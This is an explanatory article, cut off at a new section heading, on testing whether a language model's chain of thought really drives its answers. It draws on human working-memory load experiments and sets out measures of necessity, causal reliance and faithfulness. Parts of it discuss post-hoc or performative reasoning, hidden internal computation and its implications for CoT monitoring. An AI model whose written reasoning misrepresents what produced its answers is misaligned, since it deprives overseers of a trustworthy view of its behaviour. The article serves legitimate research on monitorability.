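# Cognitive load tests of whether a language model's reasoning is genuine

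## Written reasoning in language models and the idea of loading it

In a cognitive load test of a language model, researchers keep a problem the same, take away something the model may need to solve it, and measure how much worse its answers get. The method comes from psychology, where experimenters have people reason while holding something else in memory. With language models, researchers are mostly interested in the text a model writes before its answer. For a hard question, this is often several lines or many pages of what looks like reasoning, and a load test is one way to find out whether it helps the model reach the answer.

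### How a model writes

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "River" is usually one token, while a long or rare word may split into three or four. To produce the next token, the model runs the text so far through a stack of layers. Each layer does arithmetic on the output of the layer below it, and the last layer produces a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The software then picks a token, usually one with a high score. One run through the layers is called a forward pass, and it produces one token.

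The model adds that token to the end of the text and repeats the process on the longer text. Nearly all leading models work this way. They are transformers, a type of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Quanta Magazine's *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute* (2024) explains that a transformer in ordinary use can only proceed one word at a time.

A language model normally has a fixed number of layers, so it does roughly the same amount of computation for each token. *Chain of Thought Explained* (2026), from the Canadian AI institute Amii, compares 5+5 with 5*(67+99)/700+4/5. The second calculation needs more work, but a model that has to answer immediately gets about the same number of operations for both.

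Writing down intermediate results gets around this limit. Within a forward pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. If the number 27 emerges in a late layer and the next step is to subtract 7 from it, only the layers above can do the subtraction, and after a few more steps no layers are left. But once the model has written "27", the number is part of the text, and the next forward pass takes it in at the first layer, with every layer still available. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes the written text as a form of working memory because, in a transformer, it is the only route by which information gets from later layers back to earlier ones. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) starts from the same observation, that a sufficiently long run of dependent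 steps has to pass through the text somewhere. For example, finding out whether any route connects two cities on a road map takes dependent steps, since each leg builds on the legs already traced. Amii notes that a model can do this when it has room to write, but cannot do it reliably otherwise.

Some new models may not have a fixed stack of layers. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, covered reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses "recurrent depth", in which a forward pass goes through some of the same layers repeatedly before producing a token. That would allow the model to do longer calculations without writing anything. According to Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, OpenAI disputes a report that a new technique may have made the model's reasoning less transparent. The company says that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did,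 but that this was unintentional.

A model's chain of thought (CoT) is the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Chivers (2026), in *OpenAI's new Astra model has private thoughts*, uses the everyday word "scratchpad". In 2022 a team at Google showed that simply asking models for step-by-step solutions let them solve problems that had seemed out of reach. At that stage, users had to request the CoT. Developers have since built reasoning models, which they train to write a long CoT before answering or acting. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, dates OpenAI's first convincing results with this kind of training to mid-2023. The training works by trial and reward. In its plain form, the reward depends only on the final answer, so the CoT changes only insofar as some ways of writing it lead to correct answers more often than others.

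A CoT can greatly improve a model's accuracy. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on 907 fairly easy competition mathematics problems. The model got 45% of them right when it had to answer immediately and 90.6% when it had 12,000 tokens for reasoning.

### Working, or an account of working

A gap like that shows that the CoT matters for many of the problems in a set, but not what it did on any one of them, and the model evidently did not need it on 45% of these problems. If the layers can get from question to answer in a single forward pass, the answer may be settled before the first word of the CoT appears, and the model then writes the CoT for an answer it was going to give anyway. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls this post-hoc reasoning, and calls the earlier answer the pre-committed answer.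 Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, prefers "performative" CoT. Its researchers used probes in *Reasoning Theater* (2026), small classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input, to look for cases where the final answer was already present and the model kept writing. How often they found such cases varied with task difficulty.

Readers can't easily tell from the text which of these happened, because the two kinds of CoT can be identical word for word. Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026) remarks that CoTs sound like something a tutor might say, and a tutor's explanation can be correct without being how the tutor got the answer. A single CoT can also combine a few lines that the answer depends on with a lot of padding.

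Researchers disagree about how much to expect from the text. Valmeekam et al. (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, warn against treating it as evidence of human-like reasoning at all; in their experiments the length of the text had little to do with how much computation the problem called for. The evaluation organisation METR is more hopeful. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) proposes thinking of the CoT as a tool for tasks that strain memory or planning, and expects it to be most informative where the model cannot manage without the tool. Korbak and colleagues draw the line in a similar place. Sometimes a model has to think out loud because the task is beyond it otherwise, and sometimes it merely tends to. So a good deal hangs on whether the model needed the CoT, which is something an experimenter can test by interfering with it. (Whether needing the text is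 enough to make the reasoning "genuine" depends on which of several meanings one gives the word.)

Whether written reasoning is genuine matters in practice because developers read CoTs to catch misbehaviour. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that it is now common to have a second language model review an AI agent's actions, its CoT or both. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) acknowledges that the company has relied on CoTs in this way. Such monitoring works only if the CoT is related to the behaviour, and *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) points out that a CoT containing no information beyond the prompt does not help a monitor.

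### A chain of sums

A small example makes it easier to see what there is to interfere with. Take this problem:

*Start with 4. Add 5. Multiply by 3. Subtract 7. Divide by 2. Add 8. Multiply by 2. What is the result?*

The running values are 9, 27, 20, 10 and 18, and the answer is 36. When the problem is solved in the obvious way, each operation needs the result of the one before. This chain has six operations, but a chain can have any number. A short program can generate thousands of such chains with fresh numbers, so a model is unlikely to have seen a particular one in training. The program also computes every running value, so an experimenter can check each line of a CoT as well as the answer. Published experiments use similar problems. Greenblatt generated 3,000 arithmetic expressions with five to seven nested operations. Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large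 Language Models*, used word problems about money and chains without numbers, in which A becomes B, B transforms into C, and the model has to trace the last item back to the first.

A correct answer doesn't by itself show how someone reached it. These six operations together triple the starting number and add 24, so anyone who noticed that could get from 4 to 36 without passing through 27 or 10.

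A tester can make this problem harder for a model by lengthening the chain, or by keeping the same six operations and changing the conditions under which the model carries them out. Gupta and colleagues take their terms for this from Cognitive Load Theory, a framework in psychology, in which intrinsic load comes from the difficulty of the task itself and extraneous load comes from the way it is presented. Their experiments hold the problem fixed and vary the presentation. For simplicity, "load" here means any change that takes away a resource the main task may need while the main problem stays the same, which includes more than changes in presentation. Forbidding the model to write anything down is a load in this sense, but going from six operations to twelve is extra difficulty because it changes the problem itself.

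Here is the chain under five conditions. The first is the unloaded case, against which one compares the rest.

| Condition | What the model is told, besides the problem | What stands between the problem and the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Full CoT | Work through the steps, then answer | 4 + 5 = 9. 9 × 3 = 27. 27 − 7 = 20. 20 ÷ 2 = 10. 10 + 8 = 18. 18 × 2 = 36. |
| No CoT | Answer at once, with the number only | Nothing |
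| Capped CoT | Use at most 20 tokens before answering | 4 + 5 = 9. 9 × 3 = 27. 27 − |
| Filler tokens | Answer at once, after the filler | 1 2 3 4 5 … 100 |
| Second task | Also remember *lamp, river, coat* and repeat them at the end | The same working as with full CoT, if the model writes it |

With a full chain of thought, the model has all its usual resources. It can write down each running value, read it back on the next forward pass, and recheck a line if something looks wrong.

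Without a CoT, the model has no written 9 or 27 to pick up from. It still has the complete problem and all its layers, but it has to fit the work into the computation that leads directly to the answer. A model that has learned to reason in writing may do so unasked, so Greenblatt told models to give just the number, showed them ten solved examples in that format and, where the system allowed it, began the reply with "Answer:" so that the model had to produce the answer next. The share of problems a model gets right in this condition is its no-CoT accuracy. Six operations may be far too few to make a problem hard for a current model. According to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, found that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, problems that would take strong competition students an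 estimated 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models.

A cap, or token budget, limits how much the model can write. The experimenter can state the limit in the prompt, though the model may exceed it, or cut the text off at the limit and demand an answer immediately, as in the table. The number of steps that fit depends on how tersely the model writes. Twenty tokens are enough for only two or three of the sums above written out in full, but they can hold "9, 27, 20, 10, 18", which includes everything the model needs.

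Filler tokens are meaningless text, such as a count from 1 to 100, placed before the answer. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tried 17 kinds, including lists of animals and the digits of pi. They used the same fixed sequence for every problem, so the filler could not contain information about any particular one. Filler can still help because a transformer does a calculation at every token, including the meaningless ones, and each calculation can draw on the tokens before it. According to a comment on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, the numbers computed at the filler positions can therefore depend on the problem, and the forward pass that produces the answer can use them.

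The filler condition therefore restores some of the computation that a CoT would have provided, but not the written steps. The forum post *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning* argues that filler lets a model do more steps in parallel, whereas a CoT lets it do more in sequence. In the chain of sums, a hundred filler tokens provide a hundred extra places to calculate, but no place where a finished 27 can go back in at the first layer. Baherwani and colleagues caution that inserting tokens also shifts the position of everything after them and changes which parts of the text the network attends to, so they do not attribute any improvement to extra computation alone.

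The second-task condition is the closest to the human experiments. A dual-task experiment compares a task done alone with the same task done alongside another, and *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026) describes one that combines reading with arithmetic. Gupta and colleagues used three kinds of second task: keeping a sequence of three words, counting a keyword, and doing separate arithmetic. They scored only the answer to the main problem.

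It is harder to say what this condition takes away. The model can write as much as before, so any loss has to come from the two tasks competing for something they both use. For a person doing the sums mentally, that could be memory, which has to hold both *lamp, river, coat* and the running total. For a model, the three words stay in the prompt, where every forward pass can access them.

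## Memory load experiments on human reasoners

To multiply 17 by 6 without paper, most people work out 60, remember it while they work out 42, and then add the two. Psychologists use the term "working memory" for the system that keeps the 60 available. It doesn't hold much, so experimenters can fill much of it with something unrelated and see how this affects the arithmetic.

### Working memory and the dual-task experiment

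In 1974 the psychologists Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch proposed that working memory has separate parts. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* (Hagemann, Ihmels and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known form of their model. A phonological loop stores speech and rehearses it, as when someone repeats a phone number while looking for the phone. A visuospatial sketchpad does the same for images and positions. The central executive directs attention and controls how the information in the other two parts is processed.

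The model suggests a way to find out what a task requires. If two tasks both need the central executive, a person who does them together should do worse on at least one of them. If they draw on different parts, the person should manage both about as well as either alone. Interference between two tasks therefore points to a shared resource. (Researchers who study lying use loads for a related reason, on the theory that inventing a story takes more effort than telling the truth.)

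Baddeley and Hitch tested how memory load affects reasoning. Participants judged whether sentences such as "A is not preceded by B" were true of the letters AB while repeatedly saying "the", counting from one to six, or reciting a random six-digit number. The more complicated the material they had to say, the longer they took to judge the sentences. Hagemann and colleagues estimated that the condition people were in accounted for about 45% of the variance in reasoning time. Variance is a measure of how much those times differed.

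Experimenters can't tell from a drop in performance alone which resource the two tasks share. Talking aloud might just distract people or make the problem harder to read. Someone might also ignore the second task and so not be under load. For these reasons, experimenters also score the second task and include problems that people should be able to answer without the resource in question.

### Dots and syllogisms

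De Neys (2006), in *Dual Processing in Reasoning*, used both precautions in an often-cited experiment to test dual-process theory. According to this theory, people have a fast, automatic type of thinking that relies on existing beliefs and a slow type that can follow logical rules and needs working memory. If that is right, a memory load should interfere with the slow type but not the fast type.

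The test problems were syllogisms, short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. Participants had to assume the premises were true and say whether the conclusion followed. One problem was "All mammals can walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore, whales can walk." The argument is valid, but its conclusion is false. De Neys calls this a conflict problem because belief and logic lead to different answers. In a no-conflict problem, they lead to the same answer, as in "All fruits can be eaten. Hamburgers can be eaten. Therefore, hamburgers are fruits." This conclusion is false and doesn't follow from the premises, so a person who relies on belief alone will answer correctly.

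The participants were 308 first-year psychology students at the University of Leuven. They first took a memory span test, doing simple sums while trying to remember a list of unrelated words. De Neys then randomly assigned them to one of three conditions and gave everyone eight syllogisms, four of each sort. In the high-load condition, students saw a three-by-three grid with four scattered dots for 850 milliseconds before each syllogism, and after answering they had to reproduce the pattern in an empty grid. The low-load condition used the same procedure with three dots in a row, which is much easier to remember. The remaining students saw no dots.

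Load made no detectable difference on the no-conflict problems, but accuracy on the conflict problems fell steadily from no load to low load to high load. De Neys also divided the students into thirds by memory span. Under high load, accuracy on conflict problems was 13% lower than without load in the high-span group, 16% lower in the middle group and 22% lower in the low-span group. The drops in the middle and low-span groups were statistically significant, but the drop in the high-span group was not, and neither were the differences between the groups' drops.

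The students did try to remember the dots. They placed about 89% of them correctly in the four-dot patterns and 94% in the three-dot patterns.

Low-span students got fewer conflict problems right even without a load, which could have meant that they ignored logic and answered by belief. But if they had, memorizing the dots would not have lowered their accuracy. Since their accuracy fell at least as much as everyone else's, De Neys concluded that they had been trying to work out the logic and had often failed to finish. Among the fifth of students with the lowest spans, the drop was 23%.

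The no-conflict problems helped to rule out two less interesting explanations. If the dots had only made the premises harder to take in, performance should have suffered on both kinds of syllogism, since both need reading. Guessing doesn't fit the results either. Suppose the dots made students guess on some fraction *g* of the problems, with a one-in-two chance of being right each time. If their accuracy was *a* before, it would fall by *g* × (*a* − 0.5), which is a bigger drop where accuracy starts higher. Guessing should therefore have lowered accuracy most on the no-conflict problems, but the drop was on the conflict problems.

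The effect was modest, though. After accounting for the other factors, load explained about 5% of the remaining variance on the conflict problems. Because nearly everyone got the no-conflict problems right, a small loss there would have been hard to see with only four problems per student.

### Loading one component at a time

De Neys picked scattered dot patterns for the memory task because earlier research had found that storing them takes executive resources as well as the visuospatial sketchpad. To find out which component of working memory reasoning needs, experimenters have used second tasks that each load mainly one component.

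To load the phonological loop, participants repeat a fixed series of numbers aloud. To load the sketchpad, they tap a set of keys in a fixed order. To load the central executive, they say numbers in a random order, which is tiring because they have to keep avoiding habitual runs like 3, 4, 5.

Hagemann and colleagues gave these tasks to 60 Heidelberg students, divided among three load groups and a control group. The main task was a set of 18 matrix puzzles from a standard intelligence test, in which one piece of a three-by-three pattern is missing and the person picks the piece that completes it. A metronome ticked once a second for everybody, and the loaded students had to say a number or press a key at each tick. Random numbers lowered the puzzle scores, and counting and tapping didn't. The table compares this with two older studies that Hagemann and colleagues review. (The study of shapes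 and their positions tested each load in a separate experiment.)

| Main task | Random numbers | Repeated counting | Tapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syllogisms | Accuracy 6%, time 15% | No effect | No effect |
| Reasoning about shapes and their positions | Accuracy 35%, time 38% | Accuracy 8%, time 77% | Accuracy 9%, no effect on time |
| Matrix puzzles (Hagemann and colleagues) | Accuracy 15%, no effect on time | No effect | No effect |

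The percentages are shares of variance explained. Random numbers reduced accuracy in all three studies, which supports the idea that reasoning relies on the central executive. In the middle row, repeating "1-2-3-4-5" had a very large effect on reasoning time, although it is supposed to be an easy task that occupies only the loop. Hagemann and colleagues call this puzzling.

The table also shows why it matters to record time as well as errors. In another experiment, people solved an easier set of matrix puzzles while counting backwards in twos. They slowed down a good deal, but their error rate did not differ reliably from that of people working in silence. Hagemann and colleagues suggest that people can compensate for a load on an easy problem by taking longer, whereas on a hard one they lose track of too much and give up. An experimenter who looked only at accuracy might conclude that the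 easier puzzles needed no working memory.

Hagemann and colleagues checked whether the 15% was small because saying random numbers isn't much of a load. They gave the same second tasks to another 60 students whose main tasks were themselves tests of working memory, such as shifting every letter of a remembered string along the alphabet. The loads explained between 32% and 48% of the variance in those tasks, so they were strong, and solving the puzzles evidently takes more than working memory.

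Economists use loads as well, usually to make people decide more impulsively, and they have tended to treat different loads as interchangeable. Deck, Jahedi and Sheremeta (2017), in *The Effects of Different Cognitive Manipulations on Decision Making*, put four of them side by side. Each of 120 students did the same kinds of task with no load and under every load in turn:

- remembering an eight-digit number
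- remembering a pattern of dots in a four-by-four grid
- listening to a series of letters and clicking whenever one matched the letter three places back
- answering within 3 or 5 seconds instead of 21

With no load, the students got 81% of multiplications like 7 × 16 right. Their score fell to 69% with the number and 67% with the letters. The dots made little difference (79%), but the short deadline lowered the score to 24%, partly because many students ran out of time. The conditions ranked in the same order on pattern puzzles.

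Deck and colleagues also included trivially easy items. Students completed 93% of the easiest patterns without a load, 86% to 88% with a memory load, and 78% under a deadline. A short deadline reduces the time for reading and clicking as well as thinking, so a drop under time pressure is harder to attribute to reasoning. Deck and colleagues recommend using the eight-digit number as the load.

The weak result for dots raises a slight doubt about De Neys's experiment, which relied on them. His grid was smaller, but he showed it for less than a second, while Deck and colleagues showed theirs for three. The main tasks also differed, so the two results don't contradict each other. They do suggest that "under load" is too vague a description of an experiment. Ball, Katz and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of cognitive load on economic decision-making*, describe the results of load studies as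 mixed, so they set out to replicate an influential one.

The memory load also hurt some people more than others. Deck and colleagues gave everyone a cognitive reflection test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. The eight-digit number cut multiplication scores by about 18 percentage points for students who did well on this test and by about 4 for those who did badly. People who tended to answer on impulse lost less, a pattern De Neys had looked for in his low-span students and not found.

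### Correct answers that survive a load

De Neys's experiment compared people who reasoned under a memory load with others who had no load. In the two-response method, each person answers every problem twice, first quickly and under load, then with no load or time pressure. The experimenter can then see whether further thought changed the answer.

Franiatte, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Adieu Bias*, ran a version of the memory load experiment with 147 French speakers. In one problem, there are 140 adults and children in a park, with 100 more adults than children, and participants had to work out the number of children. The correct answer is 20. The answer that first comes to mind is 40, but then there would be 140 adults and 180 people in total.

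The first sentence of the problem appeared for two seconds, followed by a grid of four dots for another two. The participant then saw the whole problem and had eight seconds to choose an answer. Other kinds of problem had limits of three or five seconds. Next, the participant picked out the dot pattern from four alternatives. Finally, the participant gave a considered answer to the same problem, with no dots and no time limit. The experimenters discarded trials where the first answer came too late or the participant chose the wrong pattern.

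If people always needed working memory to answer such problems correctly, hardly any first answers should have been correct, but 37.8% were in one group and 32.8% in the other. Random guessing would have scored about 42% on this mix of problems. The participants weren't guessing, though, because about 90% of first answers were correct on matching problems where the tempting answer was the right one. Some people seem to have resisted the tempting answer within a few seconds while remembering dots.

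Results like this led De Neys and others to propose that people have "logical intuitions", meaning that on simple problems the logically correct answer can occur to them automatically, alongside the tempting one. They also point out that people tend to be slower and less confident on conflict problems even when they get them wrong, as if they sensed that their answer was wrong.

Kosourikhina and Handley (2025), in *Conflict detection with invalid inferences*, doubt that these intuitions are logical. The argument pattern "If P then Q; P; therefore Q" is valid, but "If P then Q; Q; therefore P" is not, since Q might be true for some other reason. Both sound fine, perhaps because the same terms appear in the premises and the conclusion and none is negated. Someone who accepts any argument that matches in this way will accept the valid pattern without noticing its logic, and will wrongly accept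 the invalid one too.

Kosourikhina and Handley gave 97 students arguments in these patterns and two related ones, using nonsense words so that their beliefs couldn't help them, and allowed seven seconds for each. The students accepted 73% of the valid arguments and 66% of the invalid ones, so any fast sense of logic they had didn't help them much.

They also measured confidence, using arguments with real content. In one, students were asked to suppose that any animal that meows is a dog, and then to judge whether a particular dog must meow. The argument is invalid and its conclusion is unbelievable, so researchers would normally class it as a no-conflict problem and expect people to reject it confidently. But among invalid problems, average confidence was lower on those classed as no-conflict (66 out of 100) than on those classed as conflict (72). Valid problems showed the usual pattern,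 with 76 for no-conflict and 69 for conflict. This makes sense if the students felt that the invalid conclusions followed, because that feeling would conflict with what they knew about dogs.

The paper's subtitle, *All heuristics, no logic*, is stronger than the first of these results can support alone. The difference between 73% and 66% narrowly missed statistical significance, so it may reflect some weak sensitivity to logic. Still, the experiment exposes a weakness in the load argument. A correct answer under load shows that the person could reach it with little working memory, but not that they reached it by logic. An experimenter can't tell whether they used logic or the surface cue if the two agree on every problem.

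Practice causes a different difficulty. A child learning to add may need fingers and full concentration for 4 + 5, while most adults just know that it's 9. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, classify such overlearned rules as fast, automatic thinking. They warn against assuming that fast thinking is always biased and slow thinking always correct. In their account, slow thinking is slow because it needs working memory, but people can reach many good answers without using working memory.

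Whether a load interferes with a task depends on the person's history as well as on the task, and it can change within an hour. Franiatte and colleagues presented one kind of problem at a time. Midway through each kind, they gave one group three practice problems with a short explanation of the right answer and the tempting wrong one. That group's share of correct first answers rose from 37.8% to 82.8%, compared with a rise from 32.8% to 39.2% in the group that got the practice problems without explanations. Most of the trained participants no longer needed the second, unhurried stage to get the answer right. A short explanation isn't the same as years of practice, but both can enable people to solve problems under load that they couldn't solve under load before.

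An automatic answer may still involve intermediate steps. Some adults may recall that 7 × 16 is 112, while others may do the two multiplications and the addition so fluently that remembering a few dots doesn't interfere. If both groups stay accurate under load, the experiment can't tell them apart.

### One process or two

The argument so far is that load hurts performance on conflict problems but not on the others, so two different types of thinking must be responsible. Critics have disputed that inference for years. In *Two Is Not Always Better Than One* (2009), Keren and Schul questioned whether two-system theories were coherent and whether the evidence supported them.

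Evans and Stanovich replied to these and other critics in their 2013 paper. They conceded that theorists had compiled long lists of opposites, such as conscious versus unconscious and abstract versus concrete, and that the features assigned to each type of thinking didn't reliably occur together. They kept only a short definition, in which the slow type needs working memory and makes it possible to reason about imagined situations, while the fast type does neither. They also agreed that a conflict between belief and logic shows only that two things influence the answer, which is not enough to prove that there are two processes.

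They thought the load experiments showed more than that load makes problems harder. If that were its only effect, people should guess more, and guessing would weaken the influence of both belief and logic. In experiments with load and time pressure, however, logic had less influence and belief had more. They added that brain imaging shows different regions active when people answer by belief and by reasoning, and that people with higher intelligence scores do better mainly on problems where they have to overcome a tempting answer.

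The single-process view has gained some ground since then. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2018), in *Are there two processes in reasoning?*, examined experiments in which people judge whether the conclusion of an argument is plausible or whether it must be true. Many psychologists had taken these judgments to involve different kinds of thinking. They compared a large set of models with three collections of data, and the only testable model that fitted all three used a single quantity, the strength of the argument, with separate thresholds for "plausible" and "must be true". That result concerns instructions, but a similar idea applies to memory loads.

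A memory load can seem to affect only hard problems even when people use one process for easy and hard problems and the load affects it equally in both cases. For example, one quantity, *x*, might determine the probability of a correct answer through a common S-shaped curve, *p* = 1 / (1 + e^−*x*). If *x* is 4 on an easy problem and 1 on a harder one, the probabilities are 98% and 73%. A load that subtracts exactly 1 from *x* in both cases lowers them to 95% and 50%. Accuracy falls by 3 points on the easy problem and 23 on the harder one, and in a small experiment nobody would notice the 3-point loss.

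The usual statistical tests compare drops in percentage points, so they can't distinguish this from a real difference in kind. In *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology*, Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2019) recommend state-trace analysis, a method from 1979 that assumes only that an increase in the underlying quantity never moves the score in the opposite direction. The curve can otherwise take any shape, and that shape can differ with and without a load.

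Suppose people judge four kinds of syllogism, and we record how often they accept the conclusion as valid. These numbers are invented.

| Syllogism | No load | Load, outcome A | Load, outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid, unbelievable | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Invalid, believable | 50% | 55% | 65% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 65% | 60% | 50% |
| Valid, believable | 90% | 90% | 90% |

In both outcomes, the load reduces the effect of logic on people's judgments and increases the effect of belief, as dual-process theory predicts. Without a load, acceptance is on average 45 points higher for valid arguments than for invalid ones. With a load, the difference is 40 points in outcome A and 30 in outcome B.

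A state-trace analysis plots each kind of syllogism as a point on a graph, with the no-load rate on the horizontal axis and the loaded rate on the vertical axis. In outcome A the points are (15, 15), (50, 55), (65, 60) and (90, 90). A single rising line can pass through all of them, so one quantity, such as how strong the argument seems, could account for all the results. In outcome B the middle points are (50, 65) and (65, 50), so the line would have to fall between them. No single quantity can explain this, because the valid, unbelievable syllogism would need to seem stronger than the invalid, believable one to explain the first column, and weaker to explain the last. Real data are noisy, so researchers test statistically whether a reversal is larger than chance would produce.

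Stephens and colleagues applied the method to nine papers that Evans and Stanovich had cited as evidence for two types of thinking. They found that many of the effects could be explained without two processes. For example, in a well-known 2005 experiment, people judged syllogisms with and without time pressure. Time pressure increased the effect of belief on their judgments and reduced the effect of logic. But when Stephens and colleagues plotted the four averages, the points lay very close to one rising curve, as in outcome A.

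The same reasoning applies to De Neys's result. If accuracy falls on conflict problems and stays the same on no-conflict problems, a plot of one against the other is a flat line, so neither score rises as the other falls. Even a clean selective drop therefore can't rule out a single process. The experimenter would need a change that moves the two scores in opposite directions. Anyone who applies the inference to language models will have the same problem.

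State-trace analysis also has a weakness, because two processes can produce points on one curve just as one process can. In the 2005 experiment, people accepted invalid, believable arguments more often than valid, unbelievable ones even when they had plenty of time. Relying more on belief and less on logic would only have widened that gap, so the order could hardly have changed even if dual-process theory were true. A fair test of the theory would need syllogisms on which unhurried people favor logic over belief, like the ones in the table.

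The re-analysis also doesn't affect the brain imaging evidence, and Evans and Stanovich's point about guessing still counts against the idea that load just adds noise. Their point doesn't count against a single measure of argument strength, because outcome A also shows more influence of belief and less of logic. The load experiments alone don't settle how many processes there are. De Neys's causal finding doesn't depend on that number. He randomly assigned students to conditions, and those who had to remember four scattered dots got fewer of the conflict problems right.

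## What counts as genuine reasoning

De Neys had only his students' answers to go on. A language model also leaves a text, so someone who asks whether its reasoning is genuine may be asking about the text, the answer, or what the network did in between. There are really four questions here, and the answer can be yes to one and no to another:

- Does the model carry out the steps, either in writing or inside the network?
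- Is the CoT necessary, meaning that the model could not have reached its answer without it?
- Is the CoT load-bearing, meaning that altering its steps changes the answer?
- Is the CoT faithful, meaning that it correctly reports what produced the answer?

### Carrying out the steps

In the chain of sums, a model carries out the steps if it computes each running value from the previous one, whether or not it writes the values down.

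*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard. It treats reasoning as a search in which intermediate results help decide what to do next and when to stop. Looking for a route between two cities would qualify, but the chain of sums would not, because the problem lists six operations in order and leaves nothing to decide. The looser standard is enough for asking whether a model takes the steps a problem requires, and there is evidence that a model can meet it without writing a word.

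Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for such hidden steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. They built a more readable approximation of the network, whose components often correspond to recognizable concepts, and traced which components influenced which. Given the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". The trace ran from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, which suggests that the model had not simply memorized the answer. To check this, the researchers replaced the activity representing Texas in the original network with the activity for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

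They also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. The model was taking the two steps and, at the same time, a shortcut, which is a learned association that gives an answer without the steps the problem calls for. So even this question doesn't always have a yes-or-no answer.

Lindsey and colleagues also traced the prompt (4 + 5) * 3, which is how the chain of sums begins. The trace suggested that the model worked out 9 internally and then used it in the multiplication. They got a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried and published the successes, so their cases show what a forward pass can do but not how often it does so.

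### Needing the text and relying on it

A no-CoT condition can show whether a CoT was necessary. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) have the model answer immediately and measure the probability it gives to a particular answer. If that probability is below 0.01, they count a CoT as necessary for reaching that answer.

Suppose a model gets 36 when it writes out the chain of sums. The chain of thought (CoT) was necessary if the model gives 36 a probability of 0.004 when it has to answer immediately, but not if it gives 36 a probability of 0.3, even though it would usually get the problem wrong without the CoT. The test suits questions with many possible answers. On a yes-or-no question, a model that can't work out the answer may still give each option a probability of about one half, so the test would count hardly any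 CoT as necessary.

An experimenter has to change a CoT to find out whether the model's answer depends on it. Suppose someone changes "9 × 3 = 27" to "9 × 3 = 28" and lets the model continue from there. A model that relies on the text should then get 21, 10.5 and 18.5, and answer 37. If it still answers 36, it either corrected the error or wasn't using that line.

A CoT can be necessary without being load-bearing if the model needs the extra forward passes that come with writing but not the content of what it writes. Filler tokens would then work just as well. A CoT can also be load-bearing when the model could have answered without it. The model may still follow an error in the CoT to a wrong answer, just as someone who knows that 7 × 16 is 112 may follow a miscopied line of working to a wrong total.

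### Determining an answer without causing it

An answer can follow from a CoT that did not produce it, as Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) show in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*. In faithful reasoning, the information that matters for the answer goes from the prompt (P) to the CoT (C) and then to the answer (A), while in unfaithful reasoning some of it goes directly from P to A. They break faithfulness down into three properties.

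A CoT is *sufficient* if it leaves a reader with little doubt about the answer. Formally, H(A | C) is low, where H is entropy, the reader's uncertainty in bits about the answer A given the CoT C. If the CoT is only "Let me work through this carefully" and the reader considers 64 answers equally likely, the entropy is log₂ 64, or 6 bits. If the CoT ends with "18 × 2 = 36", the entropy is close to zero. Jia and colleagues use a separate language model as the reader, so that the model that wrote the CoT doesn't also interpret it.

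A CoT is *complete* if the prompt tells a reader nearly nothing more about the answer once the reader knows the CoT. The quantity here is

I(P; A | C) = H(A | C) − H(A | P, C),

the amount of uncertainty that seeing the prompt would still remove. Say the chain of sums comes with a remark that a Stanford professor guessed 40, and the model writes correct working down to 36 and then answers 40. A reader of the CoT alone would expect 36, while a reader who also saw the prompt would have some reason to expect 40. The CoT is therefore incomplete.

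The remaining property is that the answer depends causally on the CoT, so disturbing the CoT changes the answer. Jia and colleagues call this *necessity*, but this report calls it load-bearing, because it can hold even for a model that would have solved the problem without writing any text.

Now suppose the reasoning is post-hoc, and a model that has already settled on 36 writes six correct lines ending in 36. The CoT is sufficient, because anyone can predict the answer from it. But the model would have answered 36 whatever the lines contained, so they didn't cause the answer. We can judge whether a CoT is sufficient by reading it, but we need an intervention to find out whether it caused the answer.

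None of the three properties guarantees the others. A model that answered 36 to every problem would have trivially complete CoTs, because knowing the prompt would not help anyone predict its answer. A CoT can also affect the answer while leaving out something in the prompt that affected the answer too.

The causal part is awkward to measure. Jia and colleagues compared two models on difficult science questions, looking only at cases where a hint had changed the answer. Other language models judged that one model acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of these cases and the other in 54.3%. The entropy measure ranked the two models in the same order, as did a measure of how sensitive the answer was to tiny changes in the network's representation of the CoT. But when the researchers blocked the answer's access to the CoT, the answers shifted less in the model that acknowledged hints more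 often. The comparison covers only two models, and acknowledging a hint is only one aspect of faithfulness, but the result suggests that how much an answer shifts when the CoT is blocked is a poor guide to how faithfully the CoT describes what happened.

### Reporting what produced the answer

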